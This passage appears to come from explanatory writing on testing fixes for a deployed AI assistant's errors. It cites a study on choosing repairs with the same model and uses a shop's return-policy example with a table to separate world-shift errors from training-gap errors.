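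The test should use the deployed model with its normal settings. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, chose repairs for a 7-billion-parameter model by testing them either on that model or on a 14-billion-parameter one. In a simulated household, the repairs chosen with the larger model raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 points less than those chosen with the smaller model itself. Tests on a retrained version of the same model were even worse at predicting which repairs would help the earlier version. A team that updates its model should therefore test its repairs again.

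One repair can correct errors from two causes, so even a large gain over the untreated group doesn't prove the diagnosis. The shop's policy page contains both the new return period and the old gift-card rule, so adding the whole page corrects errors from world shift and from training gaps. Adding one rule at a time shows which errors come from each cause.

| Added to the prompt | Coat bought 20 days ago | Gift card |
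|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong | Wrong |
| An unrelated rule | Wrong | Wrong |
| The 14-day limit | Right | Wrong |
| The gift-card rule | Wrong | Right |
| The whole policy page | Right | Right |

Testing each rule separately shows which fact the assistant lacked for each ticket, but the shop still has to check when each rule took effect. If the shop only wants correct answers, it can give the assistant the whole page and skip the separate tests. If it also plans to retrain the assistant, it needs to know that the assistant will learn the 14-day limit from recent tickets but needs separate examples for the gift-card rule.
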